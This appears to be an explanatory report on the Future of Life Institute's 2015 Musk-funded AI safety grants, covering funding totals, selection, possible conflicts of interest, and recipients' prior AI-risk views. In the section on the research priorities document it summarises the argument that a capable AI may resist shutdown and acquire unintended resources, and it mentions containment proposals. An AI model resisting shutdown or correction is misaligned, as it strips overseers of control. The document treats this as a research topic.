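# The Future of Life Institute's 2015 Musk-funded AI safety grants: did they recruit mainstream researchers or reward existing views?

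## What was the 2015 grant program, and who paid for it?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit organisation that works on dangers from powerful technologies. In 2015 it held a competition for research on keeping artificial intelligence "robust and beneficial" and picked 37 projects, most of them at universities. Elon Musk had pledged $10 million for such research. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000. FLI spent about $2 million more of Musk's money on a second round of ten grants in 2018.

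Open Philanthropy, in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), called the competition the first set of grants explicitly intended to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. But the money could have gone to people who already shared FLI's worries, or to research that would have happened under another label. Whether the grants brought in mainstream academics depends partly on what FLI asked people to agree to, which was less than its reputation suggests.

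### The conference and the open letter

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up FLI with several colleagues in March 2014, the date given in Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* article. The tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* entry show income of $201,329 and spending of $22,410 for 2014. Volunteers did nearly all the work. The institute tweeted as @FLIxrisk, which made public its founders' concern with existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk of human extinction or of a disaster from which civilisation never recovers.

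Tallinn paid for FLI's first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", held in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015. Its 79 participants included AI researchers, company heads, economists and lawyers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge research centre that Tallinn had also co-founded, helped organise the conference. Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, described its aim as finding research directions that would maximise AI's benefits while avoiding pitfalls. The meeting produced a paper listing such directions (the research priorities document) and an open letter supporting it.

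More than 70 people had signed by 11 January, the date of CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the count later passed 11,000. (FLI's own copy of the letter carries the date 28 October 2015, but that can only be the date of a web post, since Musk was already citing the letter in January.)

The letter, which FLI still hosts under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. It describes twenty years of progress in AI and the economic value of that progress, and presents the end of disease and poverty as conceivable. The signers recommend only more research on making AI robust and beneficial, by which they mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They do not ask for a pause, regulation or any limit on what people may build. The letter does not mention extinction or use the words "risk", "danger",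 "safety" or "superintelligence", and its most negative word is "pitfalls".

A professor who thought talk of runaway machines was silly could have signed the letter without inconsistency. The letter cites the attached research priorities document, which goes much further, but only as a source of examples. A signature alone is therefore weak evidence that the signer feared catastrophe.

### Two kinds of concern

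Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, wrote the attached document with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It was later published as a journal article. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divides the subject into short-term and long-term priorities, which match two quite different reasons a researcher might care about AI safety.

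The short-term half covers jobs, law, weapons, privacy and ordinary engineering reliability, where problems can arise without machines any smarter than those that already existed. Its questions include who would be responsible if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States but 20,000 people still died, and whether "autonomy" can be defined precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons. Designers can also give a machine the wrong goal. A robot vacuum cleaner told to suck up as much dirt as possible will empty its own container and clean up the same dirt again.

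The long-term half of the document starts from the possibility that AI will outdo people at most cognitive tasks. Russell and his co-authors did not estimate how likely this was. They argued that a non-negligible chance was enough to justify a modest research budget, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. They worried that such systems could be hard to control. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being shut down, since that would stop it from finishing, and it may gather resources that its designers never meant it to have. The document proposes research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or correction, and on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that a machine might improve itself quickly and repeatedly until people could no longer keep up. On the intelligence explosion, it quotes an earlier panel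 of AI researchers who were sceptical overall but still wanted the question studied.

The same heading can cover very different problems in the short-term and long-term halves. Under "control", the short-term half deals with how an automated car returns control to its driver, while the long-term half deals with how people can stay in control of a system that has reasons to stop them.

*General safety concern* is a stated worry about reliability, ethics, weapons, jobs or law, with no claim about loss of control. *Catastrophic-risk concern* is a stated worry that highly capable AI could escape human control or cause disaster on a vast scale. Many people hold both. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the July 2015 announcement of the winners, includes project summaries that are clear cases of each. Peter Asaro of The New School wanted to work out who is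 liable when a shopping assistant or a self-driving car does harm, which is general safety concern. Seth Baum showed catastrophic-risk concern in his proposal to model the routes to artificial superintelligence, which he thought could turn out very good or very bad for humanity. Vocabulary is not a reliable guide to which concern a person has. For example, Stefano Ermon of Stanford wrote of "catastrophic failures", but he meant faulty probability estimates in things like self-driving cars.

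Press coverage blurred the distinction further. Fortune (2015) described Musk and his partners as rewarding researchers who worked to prevent "calamities". FLI's own announcement had encouraged this by referring to "potentially disastrous" consequences, although the letter mentions nothing similar.

### The pledge and the call for proposals

Musk pledged $10 million on 15 January 2015, four days after CSER's post about the letter. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reprinted the announcement, in which Musk said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money.

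That reading is generous, since the word "safety" never appears in the letter. It also omits that Musk was already an adviser to CSER, which works on existential risk, and that, according to CSER (2015), he had taken part in the Puerto Rico conference. The letter can hardly have been what first worried him. More plausibly, it persuaded him that respectable researchers would take the money.

CSER also reported that most of the money was intended for technical AI research and the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy. FLI issued its call for proposals on 22 January. According to a copy that Hibbard forwarded to a mailing list (*Request for proposals*, 2015), the round would give out $6 million, and a first application needed only 300 to 1,000 words. The main condition was that the research focus explicitly on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial", as opposed to more capable. The Future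 of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) presented the competition as support for the kind of research that the open letter's signers had called for.

So applicants had to describe a project in the letter's terms but did not have to state any view about catastrophe. This made it easy for newcomers to enter the field, and about as easy for people with existing plans to reword them.

Initial applications closed on 1 March 2015. On 30 March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported in *AI grant results* (2015) that it had received about 300, requesting about $100 million in total, and it invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. These were due on 17 May. Expert reviewers and a panel chose the winners, which FLI announced on 1 July. FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015) lists 1 September as the payment date, with one-year grants ending in August 2016 and the longest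 grants in August 2018.

FLI announced the second round on 25 July 2018, about a month before the last of the first grants ran out. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) described both rounds as part of Musk's original $10 million. By then FLI had narrowed the subject to artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability) and had largely dropped the mildness of the 2015 call.

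### Adding up the money

Published totals for the first round differ. A 2022 copy of the Wikipedia article gives $6.5 million, with no obvious source. FLI's July 2015 announcement gives "about $7 million", and its annual report for that year, *Making a Difference*, gives $7.1 million. But the annual report also lists all 37 grants, and their amounts add up to $6,704,830: $4,756,023 for 32 research projects, $1,500,000 for a policy research centre led from Oxford, and $448,807 for four conference and education grants.

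The larger figures probably count the money available, not the money granted. According to Open Philanthropy's account, Musk's contribution to the first round was capped at $6 million. Adding $1,186,000 gives $7,186,000, which is close to both of FLI's figures. Counting available money would also explain why FLI advertised an "$11M" program on a $10 million pledge.

Open Philanthropy added money to the program for two reasons. Its staff thought there were more good proposals than $6 million could cover. Musk's money also had to be paid out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project used only the first year's money, so any mix of short and long projects would have left part of the budget unspent. The extra money let FLI fund the shorter projects anyway.

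Musk's own share can be estimated from the two lists of grants.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| First round, sum of the 37 listed grants | $6,704,830 |
| Less Open Philanthropy's contribution | −$1,186,000 |
| Musk's money in the first round | $5,518,830 |
| Second round, sum of the ten listed grants | $2,000,036 |
| Musk's money visible in both rounds | $7,518,866 |
| Musk's pledge | $10,000,000 |
| Not visible in either list | $2,481,134 |

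This assumes that every dollar from Open Philanthropy went into grants. If FLI instead used Musk's full $6 million in the first round, some of it on reviewing and administration, the unexplained part falls to about $2 million. In July 2015 FLI planned to spend "the remaining $4M" on whichever areas looked most promising, and the second round used half of that.

The lists also show recommended amounts, which may differ from the amounts paid. One of them can be checked. FLI recommended $250,000 for Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, and MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits FLI with $250,252. The figures nearly match, but MIRI's total is too small to cover both that grant and the $49,310 that FLI recommended for Katja Grace's AI Impacts project, also listed under MIRI. That money may have been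 paid another way.

As for the missing $2 million or more, FLI's tax returns never show a $10 million gift. Contributions were between $2.1 million and $3.3 million a year from 2015 to 2019, then dropped to about $480,000 in 2020, which looks like a large gift arriving in instalments. In its 2015 annual report, FLI thanks the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for managing a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity. The donor takes the tax deduction immediately, and the charity makes the grants later on the donor's advice. Such a fund could have paid some recipients without the money passing through FLI's books, which may be why the annual report shows $2.9 million of spending in 2015 and the tax return shows $1.7 million.

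From 2015 to 2020 FLI reported total spending of $11.1 million, about $2.4 million more than the two lists of grants add up to. These figures don't show whether the rest of Musk's pledge went on conferences, outreach and running costs, because other donors were paying for those too and the tax summaries do not separate one donor's money from another's. Open Philanthropy alone gave FLI $626,000 in general support between 2017 and 2020.

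Musk's charitable foundation almost certainly did not fund the grants. Coren (2020) reviewed its filings in *All the causes Elon Musk's foundation has donated money to since 2002* and found assets of only $57,000 in 2015. Its largest gifts came only after Musk gave it 1.2 million Tesla shares in 2016. They were $50 million to two donor-advised funds and $10 million to YC.org, a research group tied to the start-up investor Y Combinator. The $10 million went on to OpenAI, though it is easy to mistake for the FLI pledge.

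No public record up to late 2026 accounts for the remaining $2 million to $2.5 million of Musk's pledge, and later reporting has not settled the matter. According to *Spending their money on charity* (2019), a post on the blog Socialism Or Your Money Back that copies a Guardian article, Tegmark received $9 million from Musk for FLI's research, which would cut the gap by a million if correct. VICE World News reported in early 2023 that Musk had given $10 million in 2015 and another $4 million in 2021. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page credits him with "seed funding" for the program but gives no amount. It adds that FLI no longer takes money from AI companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI.

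## How were the winners chosen, and where did the money go?

In 2015 FLI awarded $6.7 million, less than Musk had pledged, through a two-stage competition. It promised confidential expert review, like that of the big American science agencies. But its staff were volunteers with just over five months between the call for proposals and the announcement of the winners, and their advice during the competition changed what applicants asked for and possibly who stayed in.

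### What FLI asked for

In its call for proposals, the Future of Life Institute set two criteria, "topical" and "impactful". A topical project had to be about robustness or benefit, and FLI gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". Applicants could meet that priority by working on a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be a first step towards a long-term one, so they did not have to study advanced AI. Almost any researcher working on reliable software could make that case in a sentence or two.

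The call was blunter than the open letter, though. FLI wrote in its introduction that creating human-level or superhuman AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Applicants did not have to agree, but anyone who read the call knew of FLI's fear, so a mainstream researcher who applied was at least willing to take money from people who held it.

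FLI considered a project impactful if it had a high expected benefit per dollar. Its criteria included scientific merit, feasibility, the team's qualifications and a grant's possible effect on someone's career. Applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject, because FLI wanted to encourage people to enter areas that were new to them. They did not need academic credentials either. These rules helped both newcomers from computer science and people who already worked on AI risk outside universities. Seth Baum, for example, received his grant through Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, a nonprofit that administers other people's projects.

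FLI anticipated that researchers might relabel their existing plans as safety research to win safety money. *An International Request for Proposals* includes a question from an imagined applicant who wants to "repackage" a fairly mainstream AI program. FLI called this "fishing for money" and said it would not fund such proposals, or renew any it had funded by mistake.

Reviewers could enforce this to some extent, because applicants had to explain in their full proposals how the project fitted into their present research and list all their current and pending funding. But a close fit with earlier work could help an applicant as well as hurt, since reviewers also scored qualifications. FLI added that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor one for the US National Science Foundation or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but it gave no test for telling the two apart.

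### From 300 applications to 37 grants

Applicants for project grants first submitted a summary of 300 to 500 words, a budget description of at most 200 words and a CV. A panel screened the roughly 300 applications and picked about 75 finalists. The finalists then submitted proposals of up to 15 pages (20 for a research centre), with a detailed budget and the names of three referees. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and a panel met in late June to decide the ranking and the budgets.

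FLI never named its reviewers. It described those in the first round as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors. In its annual report, FLI put the number of grant reviewers at 16 but didn't explain whether that covers both rounds. FLI then recommended the winners to its donor-advised fund, which made the payments. Researchers dealt with FLI, while their universities' grant offices dealt mostly with the fund.

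About 12% of applicants won grants (37 of about 300), but the $6.7 million awarded was only about 7% of the roughly $100 million requested. (The annual report lists $105 million in requests, which gives 6%.) The percentage is lower by money because the average grant was about $181,000, while the average request was about $350,000. The 7% figure makes the contest look a little more selective than it was, since the requests date from the first round and FLI then pressed the finalists to cut their budgets.

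The panel first rejected three in four applicants based on a few hundred words and a CV. About half of the finalists then won grants. With so little information in the first round, reviewers probably relied heavily on reputation, which would have favoured well-known professors and people already well known for writing about AI risk.

FLI chose the number of finalists partly based on how much extra money it might raise. Before picking them, it asked Open Philanthropy roughly how much it might contribute, and gave it an estimate of the number of strong proposals, based on a poll of reviewers. Open Philanthropy also read the proposals and found significantly fewer "very strong" ones than the estimate had implied. It attributed the gap to FLI's double role as a partner sharing information and a fundraiser with a reason to make the proposals look good.

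### Dario Amodei's eleven proposals

Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic, was advising Open Philanthropy when he joined the review panel. Towards the end of the first round he argued that 11 proposals should advance, and ten of them did. Eighteen months later, Open Philanthropy thought, but was not certain, that those ten would not have reached the second round without him. Four of them won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two were either rejected or withdrawn; Open Philanthropy's notes did not show which.

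If that account is right, Amodei was responsible for getting about one in eight of the finalists into the second round, and for about one in nine of the winners. The ten he got through did slightly worse than the finalists as a whole, as one would expect of proposals that had been near the cut-off. Open Philanthropy counted the four that won grants as a sign of his good judgement, but they are weaker evidence than that because he was apparently still on the panel when it chose the winners. Open Philanthropy did not name the four, so outsiders cannot tell whether he was helping mainstream researchers or people already worried about catastrophe.

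Open Philanthropy influenced the grant process before it contributed any money. It had considered contributing largely because it hoped that FLI would give a potential funder more say, and FLI did. Open Philanthropy's program officer, Howie Lempel, relayed applicants' complaints and redesigned the budgets of about ten projects to fit the three-year schedule for Musk's money. Open Philanthropy eventually paid for roughly the last eight grants on the list.

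### The pressure to ask for less

FLI had advertised project grants of $100,000 to $500,000. After the first round, on the advice of its AI reviewers, it emailed the finalists that small budgets would do better. It expected "a much higher success rate" for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and a significantly higher rate again for $100,000 projects. It suggested that they take a smaller grant first and use its success to win a follow-up, which FLI hoped to offer "in the near future". Its next grants came three years later.

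FLI also limited overhead, the share of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration, to 15%. It said that $250,000 from FLI would therefore pay for as much research as a significantly larger federal grant. That holds only if the university accepts the lower rate, and some applicants did not know whether or when they were supposed to negotiate it.

The final awards match the advice closely. The median grant was $125,000. Twelve of the 37 grants were under $100,000, including ten of the 32 research projects, which put those ten below the advertised minimum. The largest research project received $342,727, and seven received exactly $200,000, which suggests that applicants or reviewers rounded budgets to a target. Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year. This surprised Open Philanthropy, which would have expected a single graduate student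 to cost more.

The size of these grants affected whether the program could recruit anyone. A professor with a large laboratory could hardly change its direction for $60,000 a year, but could add a safety question to work already under way. The same money went much further for someone with low costs who was already committed to the subject. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's forecasting project, used its $49,310 and another $8,700 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to pay a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

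The yearly instalments made things worse for university teams, which had more to plan than one-person projects. FLI issued its "multi-year" grants as a series of one-year grants, and warned applicants that a committee would review each grant every year, probably ending some and shrinking others. Some recipients told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan hires and to get their universities to approve them.

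Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets were part of the reason. It also suspected that the withdrawals partly explained why the winners included so little deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that was then transforming the field. Only one of the 37 grant titles mentions a deep network. But Open Philanthropy's explanation is uncertain, because it never got to ask the teams that left why they did, and the applicants it did talk to, who were considering leaving over money, all stayed. Its advisers also heard from applicants who were worried about who was on the review panel, which could just as easily have put off a mainstream laboratory.

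If Open Philanthropy was right, the program lost some of the established researchers it most needed to reach, because they had other funding and little reason to put up with a small, awkward grant.

### What the money paid for

The table sorts the 37 grants by the type of work proposed, using the titles and summaries FLI published. Some projects could fit in two rows. The shares are rounded.

| Type of work | Grants | Amount | Share | Recipients |
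|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical machine learning, verification and AI theory | 16 | $2,491,944 | 37% | Aiken, Dietterich, Ermon, Fallenstein, Herd, Ramana Kumar, Li, Liang, Ouyang, Parkes, Platzer, Rubinstein, Steunebrink, Veloso, Weller, Ziebart |
| Strategy and forecasting | 5 | $1,793,930 | 27% | Baum, Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Grace, Selman |
| Ethics and law | 6 | $1,053,892 | 16% | Asaro, Conitzer, Roff, Rossi, Weld, Wooldridge |
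| Value learning | 4 | $639,939 | 10% | Christiano, Evans, Russell, Sotala |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% | Salamon, Steinhardt, Vardi, Wallach |
| Economics and finance | 2 | $276,318 | 4% | Webb, Wellman |

FLI had expected to spend very roughly 50% on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education. The actual shares were 47%, 27%, 20% and 7%, if value learning counts as computer science. Education got about half its planned share, and policy got more than planned. Three of the people in the ethics row (Vincent Conitzer, Francesca Rossi and Daniel Weld) are computer scientists who wanted to build ethical rules into machines. Counting their grants as computer science would raise its share to 57%.

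The technical row is the most mixed. In the summaries the Future of Life Institute published with the list of winners, Alex Aiken of Stanford proposed software that would write its own algorithms for updating beliefs and prove them correct. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University wanted systems that notice situations their designers didn't foresee, then act cautiously and ask a person for help. Neither plan depends on machines becoming smarter than people.

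Other projects in the same row do depend on it. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge proposed a toy model of a program that improves itself and must decide whether to trust its successor. That leads to self-reference like that in the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Benja Fallenstein's project at MIRI included work on corrigible systems. Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, wanted to test self-improving machines under pressure as they grew, because he thought mathematical proofs of their good behaviour rested on unrealistic assumptions. He got $196,650, nearly as much as Dietterich.

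Value learning means getting a machine to work out what people want instead of giving it a fixed goal. Existing methods inferred preferences from choices by assuming that people choose perfectly. But people procrastinate and plan worse routes than Google Maps does, as Owain Evans of Oxford pointed out in his summary. A machine that took procrastination for a real preference would learn the wrong thing, so Evans proposed algorithms that allow for such mistakes. Paul Christiano of Berkeley proposed machines that do what a human operator would have done if asked, without having to ask every time.

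Many of the other projects had little to do with runaway machines. Long Ouyang wanted to improve tools that write programs from a user's examples. Asked for a word starting with the letter "a", such a tool might return just "a", which fits the request but isn't what the user wanted. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, which gives the total as $6.5 million and is probably the source of Wikipedia's figure, includes Moshe Vardi's plan for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and work. The summit's stated aim was to replace "typically-alarmist" media accounts with informed discussion, though this may have meant alarm about jobs rather than runaway machines.

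Most of the money in the strategy row went to one grant. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, received $1.5 million for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre. This was the maximum FLI had advertised, 22% of all the money, and more than the 18 smallest grants combined. The proposal, reproduced in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), was to develop policies for governments and industry leaders with an explicit focus on the long-term effects of AI. FLI funded no other centre. The other four strategy grants totalled $293,930, less than Stuart Russell's grant.

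Centre applicants also had an easier first round. FLI told them they were likely to get significant feedback on their initial proposals, which it generally did not offer to project applicants. It also funded its one centre at the top of the range while urging people to shrink their projects.

### Closeness to the funder

The three largest awards, to Bostrom, Russell ($342,727) and Rossi ($275,000), made up 32% of the money. Russell and Rossi both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. In November 2015, Conn (2015), in *From The New Yorker*, described Bostrom as a board member too, and as one of the leading advocates for AI safety. That was more than four months after the award, so it doesn't show whether he was already a member when the panel met.

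The ties went beyond board membership. FLI referred applicants to the research priorities document for suitable topics, and Russell had co-written that document with Dewey and Tegmark, FLI's president. Dewey then helped run the competition while still working at the institute of its largest winner, Bostrom. Tallinn's Cambridge centre, CSER, was an obvious partner for Bostrom's joint centre.

FLI's 2015 call for proposals and answers to applicants included no rule on whether its advisers could apply, or whether reviewers had to stand aside when a colleague's proposal came up. FLI limited each person or "closely associated group" to one full proposal, but did not treat colleagues as such a group, since two people at MIRI and five at Stanford won grants.

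Nearly nine years after the awards, FLI adopted the *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) now on its website. It requires directors, officers, committee members and staff to leave the room when the board or committee votes on a matter in which they have an interest. It does not list advisory board members. The policy treats deals with a person's employer as a typical conflict, so it might cover someone in Dewey's position if he counted as staff or sat on a committee.

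None of this proves favouritism. FLI may have had an unpublished rule in 2015, and its reviewers may have stood aside without one, as is normal in the kind of peer review it said it was copying. There is no sign that Bostrom, Russell or Rossi took part in the decisions. Russell and Rossi might well have won under any panel. Russell had co-written the standard textbook, and Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings. Her grant was only about $20,000 larger than the next largest, which went to Percy Liang of Stanford. Only Bostrom's award really stands out. FLI has not published the scores, the reviewers' names or the number of rival centre proposals, so outsiders cannot check how that award was decided.

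Open Philanthropy, which attended the final meeting and had seen the panel's written reports, thought the panel had chosen on quality, "without unduly prioritizing" either mainstream academia or the existing AI safety field. It knew more about the losing proposals than any other outsider who has written about them. But it was hardly neutral, since it was a co-funder, its adviser had been on the panel, and FLI staff reviewed its account before publication.

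It also disclosed at length its staff's ties to applicants. Five applicants had worked for Bostrom's institute or been research associates there, as had Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision to contribute. Beckstead was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and two applicants had submitted proposals on its behalf. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members give priority to catastrophic risk from AI.) MIRI's director shared a house with two of Beckstead's colleagues, and MIRI's previous director had become a colleague of Beckstead's too. Dewey later joined Open Philanthropy and helped write its review of the results.

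The list of winners gives its verdict some support. Six of the 37 grants went to risk-focused organisations, meaning those founded to work on catastrophic AI risk or closely tied to effective altruism and similar communities. Two went to MIRI, two to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and the summer program it ran, one to the Centre for Effective Altruism and one to Bostrom. Together they received 32% of the money, or 12% without Bostrom's centre. These figures would be somewhat higher if they included people who had links to these groups but applied through a university. Even so, most of the grants, and most of the money, went to ordinary university departments.

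Some applicants from the AI-risk community were also rejected. One group proposed to study containment, or confining a powerful AI system so that it cannot act on the outside world. Few proposals could have addressed catastrophic risk more directly, but FLI turned it down. A member of the group said afterwards that no other containment project had won money either. The original parts of the proposal had apparently looked too much like a summary of existing work. The rejection shows that sharing FLI's worries was not enough to win a grant, though one case can't show that the panel was even-handed.

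## Which recipients had voiced concern about AI risk before they applied?

At least 22 of the 37 recipients had publicly voiced some concern about AI before they applied to FLI. Only nine had clearly expressed concern that it could cause a catastrophe. Those nine received 38% of the money, but most of that share was Bostrom's $1.5 million. Without his centre, the other eight received 20% of the remaining money.

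These counts depend on what one accepts as evidence, and much of the evidence is a list of signatures that is easy to read too much into.

### A test that others can repeat

Evidence counts here only if it is public, comes from the recipient and dates from before 1 March 2015, when first-round applications closed. Publications, signatures and remarks to journalists all qualify. Proposals don't count, because applicants wrote them to win the money. Later statements don't count either, because a grant could have changed the recipient's mind.

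Each recipient then gets one of three codes: "catastrophic-risk concern", "general safety concern" or "none found". Anyone who had voiced both kinds of concern is coded "catastrophic-risk concern". "None found" means only that the search found no published concern, since the recipient may have worried about AI for years without publishing anything about it.

A signature on the open letter earns "general safety concern" and nothing higher, given how mild the letter is.

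A recipient's employer doesn't count by itself as evidence of earlier concern, but grouping recipients by employer is useful, and in a few cases it suggests a different answer from the codes.

### The seventeen early signers

The Future of Life Institute's open letter is the easiest record to check. *AI Magazine*, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American scientific society, reprinted it in the Winter 2015 issue. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by press time. The magazine printed 112 names, which its editor described as the earliest, and 17 of those signers won grants. The amounts below come from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 annual report.

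| Recipient | Grant | At the Puerto Rico conference |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | $1,500,000 | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | $342,727 | Yes |
| Francesca Rossi | $275,000 | Yes |
| Benja Fallenstein | $250,000 | Yes |
| Owain Evans | $227,212 | Yes |
| Thomas Dietterich | $200,000 | Yes |
| David Parkes | $200,000 | Yes |
| Daniel Weld | $200,000 | No |
| Wendell Wallach | $180,000 | Yes |
| Heather Roff | $136,918 | Yes |
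| Michael Wooldridge | $125,000 | No |
| Jacob Steinhardt | $88,050 | Yes |
| Moshe Vardi | $69,000 | No |
| Paul Christiano | $50,000 | Yes |
| Adrian Weller | $50,000 | Yes |
| Katja Grace | $49,310 | Yes |
| Bart Selman | $24,950 | Yes |
| **Total** | **$3,968,167** | **14 of 17** |

Early signers made up 46% of the recipients and received 59% of the $6,704,830 that FLI awarded. Bostrom's grant again skews the second figure. Without him, signers were 16 of 36 recipients (44%) and received 47% of the money, about what one would expect if signers and non-signers won grants of similar size.

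Signers appear to have won grants at a higher rate than other applicants, though FLI has never published the list of applicants. If all 112 people on the printed list had applied, the 17 winners among them would mean a success rate of 15%, while the other 188 or so applicants would have won 20 grants, a rate of 11%. Not all 112 applied (the list includes Musk and Stephen Hawking), and the fewer signers applied, the wider the gap gets. If 50 of them did, their success rate was 34%, against 8% for everyone else.

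Early signers therefore almost certainly did better. This doesn't show that FLI rewarded people for signing, because the printed names are mostly those of eminent researchers and people FLI's founders already knew, and the brief first-round applications probably favoured both groups.

### Did they sign before they knew about the money?

All 17 probably signed before Musk's pledge became public on 15 January 2015. CSER's post of 11 January named Russell, Dietterich and Bostrom as signers. On 14 January the University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015) reported that Weld was one of hundreds of signers. If the 112 printed names are the earliest, they had all signed by then.

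The order of the printed names doesn't help much in dating them more closely. The editor wrote that they appear in order, but DeepMind's three founders are listed together, as are several staff from MIRI and from Bostrom's institute, so somebody probably arranged them.

Some signers could have heard about the money privately, though. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a set of biographies of the people at the Puerto Rico conference, includes 14 of the 17 recipients who signed early. The other three, Vardi, Weld and Wooldridge, had not been there. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark described the announcement of Musk's donation as the climax of that conference. Anyone who was there for the announcement and signed afterwards knew that money was coming.

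Those 14 people, who had spent a long weekend with FLI's founders before the competition opened, received $3,574,167, or 53% of everything FLI awarded in the first round. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists three of them, Russell, Rossi and Selman, on the scientific organising committee. The programme also lists Bostrom and Selman as speakers in the session on the intelligence explosion, along with Tallinn and Musk.

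Attending the conference doesn't show that someone was worried about AI, since the guests included Google's general counsel, a hedge fund partner and several economists who studied jobs. The discussions also provide no evidence that passes the test, because FLI held them under Chatham House rules and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission.

The worry about foreknowledge also has limits, because applicants did not have to sign to get money. The guests had also accepted their invitations before the announcement, which suggests they already had at least some interest in the subject.

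### What a signature is worth

Some of the people on the printed list plainly did not fear catastrophe and could sign without changing their minds. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had published an essay titled "AI Won't Exterminate Us" a month earlier. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory and later became one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens humanity, is eleventh on the list.

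FLI's openness about its fears is a reason to give a signature slightly more weight than the letter's wording would justify. The University of Washington told its readers that the letter's publisher sought to lessen "existential risks facing society" and was focusing on human-level AI. Weld, or at least his university's press office, therefore knew whose letter it was, and a professor who found the subject embarrassing could easily have not signed.

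Absence from the list is even weaker evidence of a recipient's views than presence. Seth Baum, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Anna Salamon and Kaj Sotala are missing from it despite their long records of concern about catastrophe. They are four of the ten recipients who came from the AI-risk community, so the printed list could easily miss mildly concerned professors too.

### A three-way tally

The 37 recipients fall into three groups.

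Ten recipients came from risk-focused organisations or the circles around them: Baum, Bostrom, Christiano, Cotton-Barratt, Evans, Fallenstein, Grace, Salamon, Sotala and Steinhardt. Six of them applied through such an organisation or a program it ran. Of the other four, Christiano applied through Berkeley, Evans through Oxford, and Baum and Sotala through nonprofits that administer grants for independent researchers.

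Another thirteen had signed early or served on an AAAI panel that discussed the long-term future of AI in 2008–09: Dietterich, Parkes, Roff, Rossi, Russell, Selman, Vardi, Manuela Veloso, Wallach, Weld, Weller, Michael Wellman and Wooldridge.

The other fourteen show neither sign: Alex Aiken, Peter Asaro, Vincent Conitzer, Stefano Ermon, Seth Herd, Ramana Kumar, Fuxin Li, Percy Liang, Long Ouyang, Andre Platzer, Benjamin Rubinstein, Bas Steunebrink, Michael Webb and Brian Ziebart.

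The last three columns of the table apply the codes to the members of each group.

| Group | Grants | Amount | Share | Catastrophic | General | None found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-focused circles | 10 | $2,515,999 | 38% | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Other early signers and AAAI panel members | 13 | $2,203,595 | 33% | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Neither | 14 | $1,985,236 | 30% | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| **All** | **37** | **$6,704,830** | **100%** | **9** | **13** | **15** |

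By code, the nine with catastrophic-risk concern received $2,543,464, the thirteen with general safety concern $1,893,104, and the fifteen with none found $2,268,262.

Russell is the only person in the middle group coded "catastrophic" in the table. The research priorities document he co-wrote, released with the letter in January 2015, discusses machines that resist being shut down. Others in the group may deserve the same code for statements they had made elsewhere, so nine is a minimum.

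Veloso and Wellman are marked "none found" even though they served on the AAAI panel, because the panel was sceptical overall and serving on it is not the same as voicing concern. Their service does show that both had occasion to think about AI risk about six years before Musk offered money for it. Counting them as already concerned would raise the total to 24.

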